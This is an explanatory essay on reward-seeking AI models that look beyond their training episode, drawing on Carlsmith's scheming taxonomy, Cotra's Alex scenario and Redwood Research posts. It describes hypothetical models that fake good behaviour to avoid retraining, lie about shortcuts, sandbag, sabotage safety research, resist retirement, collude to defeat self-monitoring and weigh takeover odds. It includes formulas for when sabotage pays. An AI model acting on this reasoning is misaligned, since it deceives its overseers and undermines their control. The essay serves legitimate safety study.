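# Models that game training to secure reward in future episodes

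## Reward, episodes and behaving well for later gain

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a grader scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a second model that imitates human judgements, or a person. AI companies use reinforcement learning to turn large language models, which have first learned to predict text, into assistants and agents that write code or work through long problems.

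Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable model might come to aim for the reward itself instead of the task the reward was meant to measure. A model that aims only for a high score on its current task has no reason to influence what happens afterwards. But if it also aims for high scores on later tasks, or for every other copy of itself to score well, it has a reason to behave now as its trainers want in order to secure those scores. It may also have a reason to interfere with how scores are assigned.

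### How reward changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each next piece of text. Reinforcement learning treats each output as an action and gives rewards along the way or at the end. The scoring rule can be simple. *MAGE* (2026), a method for training language agents, gives 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss and 0 for an unclear result. It also deducts half a point for an invalid move and adds a growing penalty once an answer passes half the permitted length.

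The algorithm needs to know how much credit each action deserves, and for that it uses the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1-t} r_{T-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.729 to the return. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the return as a sum that stops when the episode ends, so it excludes any later rewards.

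In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the model first plays through an episode. For each action it took, the algorithm computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more likely, and multiplies this direction by the return. A positive return makes the action more likely next time, and a negative return makes it less likely. The basic version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives uses the return of the whole episode for every action, so it reinforces a pointless step in a successful attempt as much as the decisive one. The difference between them shows only over many attempts. Most practical algorithms also subtract a baseline, roughly the return that the model usually gets in that situation. An action with a return of 0.8 then becomes less likely if the usual return is 0.9.

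Language models typically get a single reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return. Training uses these returns to raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others, which doesn't require the model to know that reward exists. Whether models trained this way end up aiming at reward is a separate and disputed question.

### What counts as an episode

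Training sums reward over an episode, so it matters where the episode ends. Engineers usually pick a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and call it an episode. In *Scheming AIs*, a long study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) calls this unit the "intuitive episode". He warns that it may differ from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimise. Training would not penalise a model for ignoring every consequence of its action after the incentivized episode ends. If training runs from January to July, this episode can last at most six months, because no update can have responded to anything later. It may be far shorter. Carlsmith uses "episode" alone to mean the incentivized episode, which is the sense relevant to what training has pushed a model to care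 about.

He illustrates the gap with a dilemma. Each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the engineers have defined an episode as one day. Whether training favours giving depends on the algorithm, even though an agent that gives every day collects far more in total.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already run a version of this test with very simple agents. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Under plain REINFORCE, with the discount factor set to zero, the agents almost never learned to cooperate.

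Carlsmith was unsure why the pleasant surprise of inheriting yesterday's gift would not strengthen the habit of giving. For plain policy gradients a short calculation answers him. Write today's reward as $f(s) + g(a)$, where $s$ is yesterday's move and $a$ is today's. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\big(f(s) + g(a)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the agent with weights $\theta$ picks $a$. Given the current weights, today's move is a fresh draw that does not depend on yesterday's. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$ over such draws is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. The term with $f(s)$ therefore vanishes. Yesterday's gift makes the updates noisier but does not push them in any direction, and what remains is $g(a)$, which favours taking the point now.

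Other algorithms behave differently. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. If an agent mostly repeats its actions, then when it cooperates today it usually cooperated yesterday too, so its estimate for cooperating today includes some of the benefit of having cooperated yesterday. In three of five runs that Krueger and colleagues show, such an agent went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, although they had set the algorithm to ignore future reward. Population-based training also produced cooperation. It trains many agents side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving agents often gave up immediate reward for later reward. When Krueger and colleagues replaced this outer layer of selection with one that summed reward across rounds, cooperation appeared there too, but only if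 the sum covered more than one round.

AI companies also add an outer layer of selection whenever they try several training recipes and keep the model they like best. Carlsmith expects this selection to exert weak pressure compared with the training updates themselves. The experiments are tiny (the whole policy of Krueger's dilemma agent is one number), so they show what an algorithm can do but give little evidence of how strong the effect would be in a large model.

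Sometimes engineers stretch the sum on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train a language model on puzzles such as Sokoban and Minesweeper by letting it make up to three attempts at the same puzzle, with a written reflection after each failure. They call each attempt an episode. But the return they assign to an action in attempt $n$ also includes the attempts that follow:

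$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The first term is the ordinary return within the attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a second discount factor, which is 0.6 by default. An action in the first attempt thus gets credit for 60% of the return of the second and 36% of the return of the third. This is meant to reward a model for exploring early, even if the first attempt fails as a result. The episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is the whole set of three attempts, so a model that sacrifices the first for the third is doing what training pushes it to do and is not looking beyond its episode.

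*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on models that want to be selected by training, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, which need not match a transcript. For example, a model might write some code and, later in the same transcript, have to report any shortcuts it took. If automatic tests score the code and a separate grader scores the honesty of the report, the report is its own episode. A model that cares only about the current episode then has no reason to protect the code's score while it writes the report. An episode can also span several transcripts, if they all feed into one shared reward.

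Even a correctly drawn episode limits only the direct pressure of training, so a model can still end up wanting things beyond the episode. In Carlsmith's example, a model is trained to collect gold coins within a ten-minute window. It could learn to want coins only within that window or for all time, and both goals earn the same reward if they lead to the same actions inside the window.

### Training-gaming and its motives

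Carlsmith calls a model a training-gamer if it understands how it is trained and deliberately aims to do well by some part of the reward process. This process consists of collecting data about what the model did, evaluating that data, storing a score and changing the weights as a result. During ordinary training these parts agree so closely that it makes little difference which one the model aims at. Carlsmith compares a training-gamer to an engineer who aims to get good performance reviews, while a colleague aims to make good widgets. As long as the reviews are accurate, the two may produce the same widgets.

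The understanding this requires is called situational awareness. It includes general knowledge, such as how machine learning works, and knowledge of the model's own situation, such as what kind of model it is, that it is in training, which company is training it and what grader scores it. Carlsmith thinks that advanced assistants with access to email, calendars and the live internet will acquire both by default, since they need much of this knowledge to do their jobs. It is less clear how much a model needs to know about its own situation before it can game training. It could decide to aim for a high score without knowing which company is training it or what year it is.

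A training-gamer can have different reasons. Its motive is terminal if it wants to do well by the reward process for its own sake, like an employee who simply likes good reviews. Its motive is instrumental if it wants the reward as a means to something else, like an employee who needs good reviews to get a raise and buy a house. If the something else is power for itself or other AIs after the episode has ended, Carlsmith calls the model a schemer. (Words like "want" are shorthand here. Carlsmith assumes models whose behaviour is best understood as making and carrying out plans towards some objective.)

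Definitions of reward-seeking vary. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition excludes motive by design. While a grader is present, a model that wants approval for its own sake and a model that wants approval to avoid being modified both do what they believe will score well. A third model, which wants to do what its developers intended, behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Developers therefore can't tell from good behaviour in training which of the three models they have.

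### Ten episodes

Models that want reward for its own sake can differ in the period over which they want it. An on-episode reward-seeker values reward only on the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker values reward across many episodes.

In a hypothetical example, a model faces ten episodes in a row and must choose between two actions in the first. Action A gets the best available score. Action B scores slightly lower, perhaps because the model spends part of its effort leaving useful notes in a folder that it can read in later episodes.

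| | Reward now | Reward in each of the nine later episodes | Total over ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Action B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.1 |

The on-episode seeker picks A because it earns 1.0 in the first episode, compared with 0.8 for B. The beyond-episode seeker picks B because its total across episodes is 7.1, compared with 5.5 for A. Training favours A because the update after the first episode uses only that episode's reward. The extra 1.8 points that B brings in later do enter later updates, but a plain policy gradient credits them to what the model does in those later episodes rather than to the choice that produced them.

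How far ahead a model must look to prefer B depends on the numbers. In this example, a model that looked only one episode ahead would be indifferent, because it would get 1.5 points either way. One that looked two episodes ahead would prefer B, by 2.2 points to 2.0. A model that looked at all ten episodes but discounted each one relative to the one before would choose B only if it kept at least slightly more than half of the value at each step. So "beyond-episode" covers a range of models, some of which would rarely act differently from an on-episode seeker.

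The difference disappears if one episode cannot affect another. Let $r_1(a)$ be the reward that action $a$ earns now and $L(a)$ the total reward of all later episodes. The on-episode seeker maximises $r_1(a)$ and the beyond-episode seeker maximises $r_1(a) + L(a)$. When episodes are independent, $L(a)$ is the same for every action, so both models choose the same action. A maths problem that starts from a fresh prompt and ends in an automatic check comes close to this, provided the model disregards the effect of the update on its own weights. The beyond-episode seeker then loses no reward because of its longer horizon, so the updates do not correct it and the developers see nothing unusual.

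The more troubling case is a beyond-episode seeker that knows training will change it if it chooses B, so that later versions no longer look beyond the episode. It may choose A instead, give up the 1.8 points, and wait until its choices no longer affect its weights. Behaving well in training so that training does not change one's goals is called goal-guarding. From the outside, it looks exactly like the on-episode seeker's behavior, and training rewards both equally.

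### Whose reward, and until when

The ten-episode example also assumes that the model counts the nine later rewards as its own, but it may not. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, each in a separate conversation with no memory of the others. "My reward" could mean the reward of one running copy, of all copies with the same weights, or of the whole family of models that share a name.

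*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) treats a model's self-conception as something experimenters can vary. It defines a self-conception as the model's representation of what its "I" refers to, plus its judgements about whether that thing persists through a given operation. The study tests whether changing what models state about themselves changes how they tend to behave. It compares five self-conceptions. One identifies the model with its weight file, one with the running instance, and one with its family, including later fine-tuned versions and successors. The other two are based on a goal and on preferences.

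In the ten-episode example, a model that identifies with the running instance picks A if other copies run the later episodes, however much it cares about its own future. A model that identifies with its weights picks B. But each training update changes the weights, so "all copies with the same weights", read strictly, covers only the episodes between one update and the next, which may be a single batch. After release the weights may stay fixed for months, and the phrase then covers every conversation the model has. A model that identifies with its family has the widest scope, since it also cares about the rewards of models that nobody has trained yet.

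The horizon also needs a unit of measurement. Carlsmith defines the episode by calendar time, as the period during which consequences can still influence the updates, but he doubts that models will naturally think in those terms. During training, the relevant measure of time may be the number of tokens produced or steps in a simulation. These counts stop matching calendar time whenever training pauses, a simulation runs at a different speed, or a user takes a day to reply. He takes this as a reason to expect goals that extend past the end of the episode, because a limit learned in tokens or steps need not hold in hours. The unit can also greatly change how far ahead a reward-seeker looks. On a large cluster, ten episodes might finish in a minute and a hundred thousand in a day, so a horizon of ten episodes could be far shorter than a horizon of one day. A model that cares only about the current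 episode could still look years ahead if it thought that someone might later edit the score.

Researchers disagree about whether to call a model that would choose B a schemer, an ordinary reward-seeker with a longer horizon, or something in between. They also disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model when each update favours A. They don't yet know what such a model would do to the scoring process if it could change the scores.

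## The view that such a model is a schemer

*Scheming AIs* briefly discusses a model that wants to "maximize my reward over all time." Carlsmith counts this model as a schemer if its goal leads it to game training in order to get power later. He does not count it as a terminal training-gamer, even though it wants reward for its own sake. Much of the dispute is over whether the model would be seeking power, because it could game training without any thought of power.

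### Carlsmith's four classes

Carlsmith sorts models by what they aim at when they do well in training. Suppose a company trains a model to collect gold coins, and a program counts the coins and gives reward accordingly. The model might end up aiming to collect coins during the episode. Carlsmith calls this model a training saint, because its goal is exactly what the process rewards. Or the model might end up aiming to get gold things in general, since coins were the only gold things in its training. He calls this model a misgeneralized non-training-gamer. Neither model aims at the reward itself. In a later environment where gold cupcakes are easier to get than coins, the saint would keep collecting coins and score well, while the other would go for the cupcakes and score badly.

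Terminal training-gamers (on-episode reward-seekers) and schemers both aim at the score, though schemers do so for the sake of later power. Real models may mix these motives, but Carlsmith mostly reasons about pure cases.

Carlsmith separates on-episode from beyond-episode reward seekers, though both want reward for its own sake, because training pushes directly only for reward on the episode. He thinks people sometimes move too quickly from the idea that a model seeks reward on the episode to the idea that it seeks reward beyond it. His example is a 2022 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, from which he took the phrase "training game".

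This separation leaves out a model that values its total reward over all time and games training on every episode only because every episode adds to the total. It isn't a terminal training-gamer, because it cares about reward beyond the episode. It isn't a schemer, because it doesn't seek power, and it doesn't belong to the other two classes, because it aims at the score. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can game training as a means to something other than power. His example is a model that wants its designers to get raises and knows that its high scores will lead to them. He discusses such cases only briefly because the most common account of why a model would game training this way involves power.

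The gap is harder to ignore for a beyond-episode seeker, because the reward it gets now is part of what it wants. In the ten-episode example, action B earns 7.1 points, 0.8 of them in the first episode. Such a model would have some reason to score well even if it couldn't influence anything later.

### The argument from behaviour

A March 2026 Redwood Research post on whether training is more likely to produce on-episode or beyond-episode reward-seekers describes the beyond-episode kind as "essentially schemers". The best case for this label is based on how the model would behave. If a model hides its aims and works against its developers for later gains, the developers face much the same problem whether it ultimately wants reward or paperclips.

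Carlsmith explains why he fears schemers more than on-episode reward-seekers. He focuses mainly on a period when AI systems are roughly as capable as people. These systems can't yet escape human control, but they could do a great deal of valuable research, including on how to understand and monitor later systems. He wants to know which kinds of model would spoil that work. Most of what he says about schemers also applies to beyond-episode reward-seekers.

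A beyond-episode seeker has more to lose than an on-episode seeker by showing what it wants. In an experiment called an honest test, developers can offer a model high reward for behaving badly. An on-episode seeker should take the offer, but a beyond-episode seeker has to consider what the developers will do next. If it reveals itself in the first of the ten episodes to collect the full 1.0, and the developers then retire it, it misses the total of 7.1 it could have had by keeping quiet and choosing B.

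A beyond-episode reward seeker also has a stake in events long after the episode. Carlsmith imagines that no AI could take over, or seize the reward process, for at least six months. An on-episode seeker whose episodes are shorter than that would have no reason to prepare for a takeover or to help other AIs prepare. If it found evidence that they were planning one, it would report them if doing so earned reward. A beyond-episode seeker's choice would depend on who it expects to control reward in six months. It too has a reason to report the plan if it expects the developers to stay in charge, but it has a reason to keep quiet if it expects the plotters to win and to reward those who helped them.

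In February 2026, Redwood Research wrote that a competing country or a future AI might promise to reward a model later for what it does now, and that developers cannot prevent such offers. A reward-seeker that responds to them "might overall act like a schemer", for example by letting an attack through while serving as a monitor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* goes further and classifies models as schemers if they help with a takeover because they expect the winning AIs to reward them. The idea is speculative and depends on the model believing the promise will be kept.

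### Underperformance and sabotage

A model sandbags when it deliberately performs worse than it could. This matters most for tasks that people can check but can't do themselves. In Carlsmith's example, developers want to know whether someone could hack a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They ask the model to try, and they can give full reward for success because they will see at once whether it succeeds. An on-episode seeker has no reason to hold back, but a model that cares about later events might fail on purpose. The developers then could not tell whether it was unable or unwilling, and training would have no successful attempt to reinforce.

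Sandbagging only withholds useful work, but an AI might also actively try to weaken human control before it is strong enough to escape that control, which Carlsmith calls "early undermining." It might plant security holes in its developer's code to use in a later escape, or produce safety research that will fail in ways that help a takeover. Cheating for reward can also produce bad research, which he compares to software that a programmer writes to impress a boss who knows nothing about programming. Such software may be full of bugs, but it is less worrying than software written to secretly embezzle the company's money, even though a weak supervisor could miss either problem.

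A beyond-episode reward-seeker could have its own reasons for early undermining. If developers ask it to build a detector for cheating, it may build a poor one so that later copies can go on cheating. Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, points to an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat for reward sabotaged research aimed at preventing such cheating. Meinke says the model wanted future instances of itself to get reward easily, and he takes this as mild evidence that it valued reward beyond its own run. The evidence is mild because the researchers had deliberately built a model that cheats, and a model that had become hostile to safety work in general might have done the same thing.

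Sabotage also has a price. Carlsmith notes that a model which sandbags or undermines will usually give up some reward on the episode, so it is only mostly playing the training game. For a beyond-episode reward-seeker, a small calculation shows when this would be worthwhile. Let $c$ be the reward it gives up now, $v$ the reward it would otherwise get in each of $N$ later episodes, and $g$ the extra reward per later episode if the sabotage works. Let $p$ be the probability that the developers catch it and retire it, so that it gets nothing more. Sabotage then pays if

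$$g - p\,(v + g) > \frac{c}{N}$$

Suppose sabotage loses the model 1 point of reward now but raises its reward in each later episode from 0.7 to 0.71, and that the model gets no later reward if it is caught. With no risk of getting caught, sabotage increases the model's total reward if it counts more than 100 later episodes. With a 1% risk, the model has to count about 345. With a 2% risk, sabotage lowers its expected reward however many episodes it counts. Counting more episodes makes the immediate loss matter less, but it also increases how much the model loses if the developers find out.

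Carlsmith makes a similar point about schemers in general. If humans caught one, they could study how it arose and use it to warn others, which would make a later takeover harder. A schemer might therefore avoid any misbehaviour until success seemed almost certain, which it rarely would while developers were setting traps for it. A schemer this cautious would be nearly as safe, for the time being, as an on-episode seeker.

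The formula also shows that a beyond-episode reward-seeker and the standard schemer differ in how much risk they would accept. When $N$ is very large, sabotage is worthwhile if $p$ is below $g/(v+g)$. A model that wants to fill the world with paperclips gets almost nothing it values while humans are in control, so $v$ is close to zero and even a high risk may be worth taking. A reward-seeker gets good scores every day, so its $v$ is higher, and in the example it would accept a risk of at most 1.4%.

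### What counts as power

The behavioural argument shows that a beyond-episode seeker can be dangerous in the same ways as a schemer. But it meets the definition of a schemer only if it games training to gain power. Three models could behave equally well in training, all to get later reward. One only wants its developers to keep running it and scoring its work. Another hopes to gain control of the grader and set its own scores. The third wants to disempower humans so that nobody can retire it or lower its scores.

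The definition plainly covers the model that wants to disempower humans. This model is also among the AIs that most concern Carlsmith, those that aim to bring about a takeover, take part in one or benefit from one. It counts as a schemer even though it would use its power to get reward, because Carlsmith doesn't specify what a schemer must want power for.

I would be hard to exclude the model that wants control of the grader.

 

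The definition doesn't specify how much power a schemer must seek, and Carlsmith counts lesser aims as problematic power-seeking too. One of his examples is an AI that wants to escape onto the internet for more freedom and resources, even if it never expects humans to lose control of the world. But not every beyond-episode seeker would want to control the grader. Carlsmith describes a model trained in 2023 that wants its behaviour to score well by 2023 standards, even in 2024, so changing the grader in 2024 wouldn't help it. He thinks training is more likely to produce models that care about whatever process is in use, because further training would correct a model that still aimed at last year's standard.

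The model that only wants its developers to keep running it is the disputed case. Carlsmith links reward to power by saying that an AI that fails to get reward will have less power later, so less effort will go into pursuing its values. Staying in use counts as power if the term is read broadly, but not if power requires control over something. This model gains no control, since its developers can stop running it whenever they like. In this respect it resembles the model that wants its designers to get raises, because in both cases good scores lead people to do something the model wants. The narrower reading seems better, because on the broad one almost any model that behaves well in order to stay in use would be a schemer, even if it would never resist being shut down.

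However, all three models could have the same goal. A model that wants as much reward as possible over all time may settle for staying in use while it has no other options, try to take control of the grader when it finds a security hole, and consider a takeover once it is strong enough. The power condition classifies the model's current plan, which may change as soon as its options do. Developers who learned that a model merely wanted to stay in use would still need to know what it would do if it could get more.

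Carlsmith's definition of a schemer also includes models that seek power for other AIs, which matters if the model counts its successors' reward as its own. He imagines a model that could leave a backdoor in code, which a successor two generations later could use to escape. The earlier model would normally need a reason to expect the successor to share its goals or return the favour, but if it values its successors' reward, it only needs to expect that the successor will get high reward.

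He considers a similar kind of model, one that values its own survival however much its goals change, and asks why training would produce such a specific goal. One of the strongest arguments for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would make scheming worthwhile. That argument gives little evidence of how likely any particular goal is, including reward over all time. So even someone who calls a model with that goal a schemer should not assume that estimates of how likely schemers are in general apply to this kind.

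### Is reward too modest a goal?

The main objection to the label is that a model which only wants high scores lacks the ambition of a standard schemer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the "classic schemer" as an intelligent adversary with a single set of aims that it can satisfy only by controlling the whole world's resources. Many reward-seekers want something that developers can easily provide. A company can give a model full marks without giving up any control, so the model has little to gain from rebelling.

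Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two paperclip makers. One must maximise the number of paperclips across all of time and space. The other must make three to five paperclips by 5 p.m. today, and can achieve more than 99% of its goal without doing anything destructive. He thinks modest goals can also be dangerous, since a sufficiently powerful system whose goal is to solve one maths problem correctly might seize huge amounts of computing power to keep rechecking its answer. Still, he expects on-episode reward-seekers to be less ambitious than schemers, largely because their goal has a time limit.

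A beyond-episode seeker may have no such limit. Suppose a model gets full marks for as long as its developers run it, but expects them to replace it after two years. If it took over, it could keep getting full marks until the end of its horizon. If it tried and failed, it would get nothing. With a horizon of two years, it would have no reason to try. With a horizon of 20 years, it would do better to try if its chance of success were above 10%, and with a horizon of 200 years, above 1%. A model that valued all future years equally, without limit, would try at almost any chance of success, unless waiting would improve its chances.

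Redwood Research makes a related argument about what it calls "outcome enforcement". Even if humans could easily give an AI what it wants, a sufficiently capable AI might find it more reliable to take it by force. Redwood is also somewhat sceptical that an on-episode seeker would want to take over the entire world. It is more worried about AIs that care about some form of long-term success, since these AIs would have to trust humans to keep respecting their interests even after building far more powerful systems.

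The strength of this reply depends on how the model adds up its rewards. If it values each year 10% less than the year before, the first two years are worth 19% of all the years to come. It would then need at least a 19% chance of success, however far ahead it looked. It also matters whether the model wants as much reward as possible or only wants to score well whenever someone scores it. If it wants as much as possible, every additional episode benefits it, so it could always use more computers to run more copies of itself, much like the maker of unlimited paperclips. A model that only wants to score well would have little reason to resist retirement, since it would lose nothing by having no more episodes in which to score badly. The phrase "maximize my reward over all time" describes the first kind of model, but "beyond-episode reward-seeker" could cover both.

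Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes schemers from influence-seekers by how far ahead they look. Influence-seekers want their own patterns of thought to keep shaping the AI's behaviour, and they generally care about the period in which selection takes place, such as the current round of training or the time in deployment. Caring about influence for decades is more typical of a schemer. The boundary can shift during deployment, because an influence-seeker that already has all the near-term influence it can get may start to act on a once-slight concern for the long term. If the same boundary applies to reward, a model that wants reward over all time is a schemer, but one that looks ten episodes ahead is not.

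## The view that it is a reward-seeker with a longer horizon

On-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers differ only in how many episodes' reward they count, so one could group them by their final goal and treat the horizon as a detail to specify separately.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), the Redwood Research post that calls beyond-episode seekers "essentially schemers", also supports this classification. It starts with a model that pursues reward for its own sake and then discusses how broad the model's notion of reward is. It describes the on-episode and beyond-episode motivations as closer to each other than wanting paperclips is to wanting to follow instructions. Turning one kind of reward-seeker into the other might only require a change in what the model takes "itself" to be.

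### Why the target matters

A schemer's final goal could be almost anything, so developers who suspect that a model is hiding a long-term goal don't know what it would give up, what it would protect or what would satisfy it. If they know that its goal is reward, they can work out much of this from how they score the model.

For example, suppose a model cheated on a coding task with a trick that would add 0.1 to its score on every later coding task. In a separate episode, it has to report its shortcuts, and it scores 1 for confessing and 0 for denying. Developers will remove the trick if they learn of it. An on-episode seeker confesses, but a beyond-episode seeker lies if it values reward on more than ten later tasks equally, because the trick would then gain it more than the 1 point it loses by lying.

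A model that wants paperclips has little reason to lie in training. It can't make paperclips there whatever it does, so it can wait and behave perfectly. The Redwood post argues that beyond-episode reward seekers are more likely to make damaging mistakes in training, because what they want is easy to get there. This difference comes from what each model wants, so a classification based only on long-term planning would miss it.

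### Cotra's Alex

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) gives an early and detailed picture of a reward-maximiser that plays along with its training. Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people, then goes through reinforcement learning on maths puzzles, games, programming, business advice and many other tasks. People score much of this work, sometimes with the help of automatic measures.

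Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this training method is enough to automate scientific research, and that the company makes only basic efforts at safety. She asks what would follow if all of this happened, without claiming that it will.

By the end of training, Alex understands who scores it and where their judgement fails. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score better by lying about it than by telling its graders. She expects modern graders to have blind spots too. Wherever they do, a model that aims for the score outscores an honest one, so training favours aiming for the score. Magma can hire better graders or penalise the lies it catches, but Cotra thinks this changes which answers score best without stopping Alex from looking for them. In everyday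 use, Alex appears helpful and safe.

In Cotra's scenario, hundreds of thousands or more copies of a model called Alex do research after its release, faster than people can follow. Cotra argues that Alex would eventually get more reward by seizing control of the scoring than by continuing to please its graders.

Carlsmith complains that Cotra does not clearly separate reward on the episode from reward over all time, and her text supports him. She defines reward in training as the discounted sum up to the end of the current episode, but in her description of a takeover, Alex forces its rewards to stay high "indefinitely". A model that wanted only reward as she defines it would not care about rewards after its episode.

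Cotra comes closer to the distinction in the *Appendices* to her report, where she asks whether Alex would exploit security holes during training, for instance by altering the software in which people enter its scores. If developers found out, they would probably lower its reward drastically or retrain it. She thinks Alex might exploit the holes anyway if it cares about short-term reward, but hold back if it cares about something longer-term.

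She also considers developers who lower an action's score if they later discover it was bad. She expects Alex to respond by aiming for the final recorded reward, the score after all revisions. This extends Alex's planning horizon without adding to the episodes whose reward it seeks. For example, a model that seeks a good final score for Tuesday's task might act for years with a possible audit of that task in view, yet be indifferent to its score on Wednesday's task.

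Cotra also allows that Alex may not want reward at all. It could have picked up various other motives in training and still aim for high scores. For example, if it wanted to discover all the secrets of the universe, a high score would make people more likely to build similar models, which could continue the search. Magma would see the same good behaviour either way.

### A definition that covers both motives

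Both versions of Alex are reward-seekers under the definition that Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026. That definition covers both terminal and instrumental motives, because under oversight either one leads a model to do what it believes the grader rewards.

The definition is also broader than most because it counts tests and monitors as graders even after training has ended. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test is therefore seeking reward too. Højmark and colleagues exclude agents that exploit the scoring without representing a scorer, such as one that learned to circle and hit targets for points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, which can vary by task. A model may reason about graders when it writes code but rarely in an ordinary chat.

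A beyond-episode seeker clearly meets this definition, but so does a model that wants paperclips and pleases its graders to avoid modification. The definition suits Højmark and colleagues' experiments, which changed what models believed about their graders and measured how the models' behaviour shifted. It can't settle whether a beyond-episode seeker belongs with on-episode seekers or with schemers, because a model can be both a reward-seeker in this sense and a schemer in Carlsmith's.

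### Today's reward and tomorrow's

To classify the model by its final goal, we need the narrower idea of wanting reward terminally. A beyond-episode seeker wants reward terminally, but it also has an instrumental reason to want reward in the current episode, because a good score now may lead to more reward later. Similarly, a tennis player who loves winning matches wants to win her first-round match both for its own sake and because winning lets her play in the second round.

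The two reasons can be written as a sum. Let $x$ be today's score, $q(x)$ the probability that developers keep the model in use after seeing that score, and $R$ the total reward the model expects from later episodes if they do. The model then maximises

$$U(x) = x + q(x)\,R$$

A small increase in today's score is worth $1 + q'(x)R$ times its size, where $q'(x)$ is the rate at which the chance of staying in use rises with the score. The 1 is the value of the reward in itself, and $q'(x)R$ is its value as a means to later reward.

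Suppose each extra 0.1 in today's score raises the model's chance of staying in use by one percentage point, so that $q'(x) = 0.1$. With nine later episodes at 0.7 points each, $R$ is 6.3 and the instrumental part is 0.63, about 39% of the model's total reason to score better today. With 100 later episodes, $R$ is 70 and the instrumental part is 7, about 88% of the total, even though the model's final goal is the same.

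Reward in general is a terminal goal for such a model. Today's reward is both a terminal goal and a means to later rewards, in proportions that depend on the model's horizon and on how developers respond to its scores. The same is true of each later reward except the last one within its horizon, which is only a terminal goal because it leads to nothing further that the model values.

For an on-episode seeker, the term with $R$ disappears. For a schemer that wants paperclips, today's score has no value in itself, and later paperclips replace $R$. Højmark and colleagues note that an instrumental seeker has no reason to satisfy graders that can no longer affect what it cares about. A beyond-episode seeker would still have a reason to satisfy them as long as they kept giving scores.

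| | Graders score today's work, but nothing later depends on it | Nobody scores today's work, but developers use it to decide whether to keep the model |
|---|---|---|
| On-episode seeker | Tries to score well | Has no reason to impress them |
| Beyond-episode seeker | Tries to score well | Tries to impress them |
| Schemer that wants paperclips | Has no reason to score well | Tries to impress them |

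The beyond-episode seeker matches the on-episode seeker in one situation and the schemer in the other. Real models might be harder to tell apart. Redwood Research considers reward-seekers that always act on the possibility that they are in training, however strong the evidence against it. An on-episode seeker of this kind would try to impress the developers in both situations.

### Shared targets and different risks

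Two models that want the same thing can require very different precautions. Carlsmith describes two paperclip makers that share a target, but only one wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Similarly, a reward-seeker with a longer horizon has reasons to conceal what it wants and to cooperate with its copies, while an on-episode reward-seeker does not.

The model has a reason to conceal because it loses the entire $R$ term if developers retire it. Its reason to cooperate depends on whose reward it counts. Redwood Research calls actions "terminal allies" if they unconditionally work towards the same thing. For an on-episode seeker, these are the actions that share its reward. An even narrower model would care only about the return on its current action. When training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, this model behaves just like an on-episode seeker in ordinary work, but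 Redwood thinks it may be less likely to take over because its separate actions would have to find a way to collude.

A beyond-episode seeker that counts the reward of every copy has reason to cooperate with far more copies than an on-episode seeker does. Suppose one copy can give up a full point so that 1,000 other copies gain 0.01 each. An on-episode seeker refuses because it counts only its own loss. A model that counts all copies accepts because the total rises by nine points. It doesn't need the others to repay it, since their reward already counts toward its goal.

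This affects one of the easier safeguards, having one copy of a model monitor another. Redwood suggests that events in Cotra's story might have gone differently if Magma had used Alex to monitor itself. That depends on whose reward Alex wants, which is the ambiguity Carlsmith complained about. If Alex wants reward only on its own episode, the monitor has a good reason to report misbehavior, but if it wants reward for every copy, it may lose more than it gains from a report that leads Magma to retrain them all.

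A copy can also have one of the two reasons without the other. One that cares only about its own later reward has a reason to hide its aims but none to protect other copies, while one that cares about the reward of all copies, but only today, has a reason to protect them but little reason to fear retirement next month. "Longer horizon" is therefore an incomplete description, because it specifies how far ahead the model looks but not whose reward it counts.

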